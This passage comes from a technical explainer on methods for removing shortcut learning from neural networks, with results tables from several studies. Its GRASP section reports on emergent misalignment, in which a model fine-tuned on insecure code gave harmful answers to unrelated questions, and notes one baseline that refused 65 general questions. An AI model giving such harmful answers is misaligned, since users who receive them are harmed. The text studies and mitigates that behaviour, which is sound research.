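The gradient ∇f(a) shows how the output responds to a small change in each activation, so the penalty is zero when a small step along v has no effect. In the example, the gradient is the last layer's weights, (1, 2). Its product with v is 2.2, which gives a penalty of 4.84. The weights (0.8, −0.6) reduce the penalty to zero and give every cow a score of 0.8 and every camel a score of −0.8, with or without grass. Fine-tuning can find such weights because the usual loss still rewards correct answers, while projection has nothing to preserve accuracy.

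Dreyer and colleagues freeze the layers up to the chosen layer, so that v keeps its meaning, and use pattern-based CAVs, which matched the true direction better. They tested three kinds of network on four tasks. For three of the tasks, they planted an artifact in one class: a hidden message in skin-lesion images, extra brightness in hand X-rays, and a time stamp in ImageNet photographs. The fourth task was classifying hair colour in CelebA, where collars rarely appear with blond hair. The table averages their results over the 12 combinations of network and task. In the biased test sets, every picture contains the artifact.

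| Correction | Accuracy, clean test | Accuracy, biased test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 53.7% |
| Projection | 69.5% | 56.7% |
| Adding the artifact's direction during fine-tuning | 79.2% | 64.7% |
| Penalizing sensitivity to marked pixels | 80.3% | 60.8% |
| Penalizing sensitivity along the concept vector | 79.1% | 72.4% |

The concept penalty had the best or joint-best accuracy on the biased test in all 12 cases, and it lowered accuracy on the clean test by at most 5.5 percentage points. Projection was erratic. On hand X-rays, it raised one network's accuracy on the biased test from 49.8% to 77.4% without lowering its clean accuracy, but on CelebA it cut the same network's clean accuracy from 93.7% to 56.6%.

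The penalty can also apply to a single class. Time stamps had been added to pictures of a fish, the tench, so they are a shortcut for the class "tench", but the same features help to recognize a digital clock or a scoreboard. Projection lowered accuracy on such classes, while a penalty for "tench" alone preserved it.

The penalty measures only the effect of small steps, so a network with several layers after v could be insensitive to slightly more grass and still react to a whole meadow. The improvement on the biased tests suggests that this wasn't a serious problem for these artifacts.

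### Correcting only some pictures

Bareeva and colleagues keep projection but apply it only under a certain condition, which can be that a detector finds the artifact in the picture, that the network predicts a class associated with the artifact, or both. Otherwise, the activations pass through unchanged, so the network would keep the information about a zebra's stripes when there is no hurdle in the picture.

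For the ResNet-18 with the green box, projecting only when a detector found the box gave 97.6% accuracy on clean pictures and 97.0% on pictures with the box, up from the original network's 12.1% on the latter. For the two other networks, accuracy on pictures with the box was only 3.0%, below the original 27.3% and 6.1%. Projection had failed to remove the box's influence in those networks, and limiting it to pictures where the detector found the box could not correct that.

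The researchers also corrected skin-lesion classifiers for plasters, skin markings and light reflections, three artifacts that occur naturally in the data. The table shows results averaged over three networks. The last column is from a test in which the researchers added a reflection to every picture.

| When projection applies | Accuracy, clean pictures | Accuracy, added reflections |
|---|---|---|
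| Never | 82.7% | 42.7% |
| Always | 58.8% | 51.2% |
| When a detector finds the artifact | 81.9% | 44.5% |
| When the network predicts an associated class | 80.0% | 57.6% |
| When both conditions hold | 82.2% | 46.9% |

All three conditions avoid most of the damage to clean pictures, but the detector condition gains less than 2 points on pictures with reflections, even though all of them need correcting. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions are sometimes inaccurate and that the correction then fails to activate. A borrowed detector would cause the same problem if its old threshold were too high for the new data. Using the predicted class as the condition requires no detector and worked better here, but it requires knowing which classes the artifact affects.

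Even with a perfect detector, projection would still get both pictures with grass wrong in the cow and camel example, though it would restore the correct answers for the two pictures without grass.

### Retraining only the last layer

In that example, the activations contain everything needed to tell cows from camels, and the only fault is in how the last layer weights them. *Last-layer retraining* freezes the rest of the network and fits a new last layer to data in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label. If that data had equal numbers of the four kinds of picture, the new layer could classify all of them correctly, without a concept vector or a penalty.

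The approach is associated with 2022 work by Kirichenko and colleagues. As *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) summarizes it, networks that rely on shortcuts still learn core features but give them too little weight in their decisions. If so, a new last layer may be enough to correct this, and a linear classifier takes little compute to train.

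Experiments described earlier show two limits of retraining the last layer. In the *BiasFlow* tests, a new last layer fitted to biased faces brought the shortcut back, so retraining needs balanced examples. Someone usually has to label the shortcut to select those examples, unless a method such as SAGE generates them. The shortcut can also persist because of the frozen layers. In the age experiment by Salman and colleagues, gender still affected the predictions after they retrained the last layer on balanced faces.

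Hakemi and colleagues propose an even smaller change. They copy the network and train the copy's last layer to recognize the shortcut as a class. They then use activations and gradients to find the connection that contributes most to this class, and change only that connection's weight in the original network. They report results that match or beat leading methods. The method doesn't need labels for combinations of class and shortcut, but it does need examples of the shortcut to train the copy.

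### Switching off sparse latents

A vector fitted to a few dozen examples can easily mix concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them first. It is a small network that converts a layer's activations x into a much longer list h, in which most numbers are zero, and then reconstructs x from that list:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂h + b₂,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In its basic form, training minimizes

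‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

so the autoencoder has to reconstruct the activations accurately from a few active entries. Each entry is called a *latent*, and ideally each latent stands for one concept. Removing a shortcut then means finding the latents that respond to it, setting them to zero and reconstructing the activations without them.

#### A score for removal

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, made this into a benchmark for language models. One of its tests uses short biographies:

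1. Train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. It learns to use gender as well as profession.
2. Train a probe to predict gender, and rank the latents by how much they contribute to its predictions.
3. Set the top latents to zero. The main results use 20.
4. Test the profession classifier on biographies with all four combinations of profession and gender.

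The score is

(A_ablated − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base),

where A_base is the classifier's accuracy before the change, A_ablated its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If these are 60%, 74% and 95%, the score is 14 / 35 = 0.4, so removing the latents closed 40% of the gap. An increase from 90% to 90.8% with an oracle at 92% would also score 0.4, so the score alone doesn't show how much accuracy improved.

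The autoencoder learns without labels, but the second step needs them, and someone has to identify gender as the shortcut. After the change, the test adds the autoencoder's reconstruction error back to the activations. This prevents an inaccurate reconstruction from disrupting the classifier, but any trace of gender that the autoencoder failed to capture stays in the activations.

#### Results on language models

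Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders on two language models. On the larger one, Gemma 2 2B, *Matryoshka* autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow concepts together, were the best at removing shortcuts. They reconstructed the activations slightly less accurately than some rivals, so reconstruction accuracy was a poor guide to how well an autoencoder removed shortcuts. Their advantage at removing shortcuts did not appear on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

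For most other types, a longer list of latents lowered the removal score. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a broad concept splits into many narrow ones, making it harder to remove with a fixed number of latents. In a related problem, *feature absorption*, a latent for "starts with S" may respond to 95% of words beginning with S but miss an arbitrary 5%, because more specific latents respond to those words instead. Switching off the general latent would leave the concept intact for those words.

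*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) trains the autoencoder so that the dot product between the direction each latent detects and the direction it writes is exactly one. This improved the removal score on Pythia-160M at every level of sparsity. On Gemma 2 2B, standard training was slightly better when about 110 or fewer latents were active at a time, and the new method was better above that. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that their method helps more when the autoencoder has to be more selective, but the Gemma results show the opposite pattern, because the method did better with more active latents, which means less selectivity.

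In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) combine several autoencoders because each finds only some of the available concepts. They either train the autoencoders independently from different random initial weights or train each new one on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct. They report that these ensembles can remove spurious correlations better than a single autoencoder.

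#### Results on CLIP

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to images. They switched off latents whose average activation on pictures with the shortcut exceeded that on pictures without it by a chosen margin. CLIP classified the pictures by comparing them with text descriptions, without any training on the task. In their version of CelebA, the label was gender and the shortcut was blond hair.

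| Test | Original CLIP, worst group | No loss of overall accuracy allowed | Loss of up to 4% allowed in other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.8% | 81.1% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds | 22.4% | 24.6% | 36.6% |

These results are for the best layer in each setting. The improvement on CelebA is useful, but on Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst group is still well below the 50% expected from guessing. Joseph and colleagues suggest that a diffuse feature such as a water background becomes entangled with other features as it passes through the network, which could explain why early layers worked best for Waterbirds and later ones for CelebA.

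The method did better against misleading text. CLIP may call an object a tiger if someone writes "tiger" on the picture. This is a more extreme version of the logo problem with trucks. Switching off 495 of 49,152 latents raised accuracy on three sets of such pictures from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by only 0.7 points. A specialized defence that adds a learned token to the text prompt was slightly better on two of the three sets, and combining both methods raised accuracy on the third to 88%.

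### Blocking new reliance during fine-tuning

GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns), a method for language models, is designed to work without anyone naming the shortcut. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, partly to prevent *emergent misalignment*. Researchers had seen this when fine-tuning a model to write code with security flaws also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

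Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat this as shortcut learning. The prompt used to generate the code asked for subtle, hidden flaws, so every example combined the task of writing insecure code with a malicious persona, and the model learned both. Betley and colleagues had earlier found that the same kind of code did not cause the broader misalignment when it was presented as teaching material.

#### How it works

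GRASP uses LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that keeps each original weight matrix W and learns a simpler matrix ΔW to add to it. It has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model normally and save ΔW for each matrix.
2. Split each ΔW into a sum of terms σuvᵀ, called a singular value decomposition. Each term responds to one input pattern v by writing one output pattern u, with strength σ. Keep u and v from the strongest term as the suspected shortcut.
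3. Discard the fine-tuned weights and start again from the original model. At every training step, replace the gradient g with

g′ = g − (uᵀgv) uvᵀ.

Suppose u and v are both (1, 0), and the original W has a 2 in its top-left corner. If the gradient has the rows (−4, 1) and (1, −2), the projected gradient has the rows (0, 1) and (1, −2). The other three entries of W can change, but the 2 keeps its pretrained value, which is the main difference from projecting activations. If the pretrained model used that connection for something useful, the fine-tuned model still can, but fine-tuning can't strengthen the connection.

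The constraint leaves the top-right entry free to grow. That entry writes the same output pattern in response to a different input, so the model might still acquire the shortcut another way. The optimizer also rescales the gradients after the projection, which can let some of the blocked change back in. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues checked this on one model and found that little of it returned, with the blocked direction's average share of the size of the weight change falling from 0.718 to 0.015.

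#### Three assumptions instead of labels

The method assumes that each example's gradient is the sum of a shortcut part and a task part. It then makes three further assumptions:

- **The shortcut is coherent.** It pushes the weights in the same direction, uₛvₛᵀ, in every example, and only the strength α varies.
- **The task is complex.** Its average gradient μ is spread about evenly over many directions, r in total. Financial advice, for instance, covers mortgages, taxes and pensions.
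- **The shortcut is surprising.** The pretrained model didn't expect the persona to accompany the task, so the average strength ᾱ is much larger than the whole of μ and the noise from a limited sample.

Under these assumptions, the paper proves that

|u · uₛ| × |v · vₛ| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖ / (ᾱ√r) − sampling error.

The left side is 1 if GRASP finds the exact direction. If ᾱ is four times ‖μ‖ and the task covers 25 directions, the left side is at least 0.9, ignoring the sampling error. More data shrinks only the last term. A second theorem limits the harm to the task. Blocking the direction removes at most about 1/√r of the average task gradient, or 20% with 25 directions.

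GRASP therefore needs no concept labels, because it assumes that the largest coherent change is the unwanted one, but nothing in ΔW shows that this is true. A company might fine-tune a model on varied documents to teach it an unusual house style. GRASP would block that style because it would be coherent and surprising. As with the coloured digits, the method produces the same result for users with opposite goals.

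Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that the theorem rightly doesn't apply when a correlation isn't surprising. But the algorithm still finds a strongest direction and blocks it. They suggest inspecting the direction and using domain knowledge to decide whether to remove it, which is sensible but requires the outside information that the method was supposed to avoid.

They chose datasets where the assumptions seemed plausible, and found that one direction dominated ΔW, accounting for 60% of its variance in one experiment and 63% in another. This supports the first assumption, but "much larger" overstates the difference. If the top direction is the shortcut and everything else is the task, 60% of the variance makes the shortcut only about 1.2 times as large as the task. Even if the task were spread evenly over the 15 other directions that this LoRA update allowed, the theorem would guarantee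 an alignment of only about 0.6. The method may do better than the theorem guarantees, so the experiments are more important evidence.

#### Insecure code

In the first experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model on insecure code and asked it eight general questions 100 times each. They measured task performance as the share of code completions with a vulnerability, which was 39.9% before fine-tuning. They compared GRASP with two versions of concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which they describe as removing labelled concept directions from the activations during training. They also tested their own gradient projection with a direction taken from answers labelled as aligned or misaligned.

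| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, all answers | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT-PCA | 0.5% | not given | 84.8% |
| CAFT-SAE | 2.4% | not given | 87.3% |
| Labelled direction, 1 pass through the data | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, 2 passes | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
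| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP eliminated the measured misalignment and kept nearly all the task performance, whereas misalignment returned with longer training when the direction came from labels. The preserved performance supports the assumption that the blocked direction was the shortcut, since blocking the task's main direction should have hurt performance. Zero misaligned answers out of 800 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, and the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning is smaller among coherent answers, where misalignment started at 4.0%.

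#### Medical advice and politics

The second experiment fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 7,049 conversations containing subtly bad medical advice. The intended task was to give bad advice on medical questions without becoming misaligned on other subjects. GRASP cut the share of coherent answers that were misaligned from 2.7% to 0.5%, or from roughly 20 answers to 4. A judge model's score for how well the medical answers matched the intended style stayed at 2.28 out of 5.

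Two baselines removed GRASP's directions from the activations instead. Removing them during training left more misalignment than GRASP did (1.3%) but gave a higher style score (2.85). Removing them only when the model was answering reduced misalignment to 0.3%, but the style score fell to 1.18 and the model refused 65 of the 800 general questions.

The third experiment used 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's score for right-leaning answers on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. Fine-tuning with GRASP raised it less than half as much, to 0.397. Removing the same directions from the activations during training gave a score of 0.459, and removing them after training gave 0.416.

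GRASP also scored 0.99 out of 5 for the substance of its financial advice, compared with 0.77 for ordinary fine-tuning. But the original model scored 1.69, so fine-tuning on these posts made the advice worse with either method.
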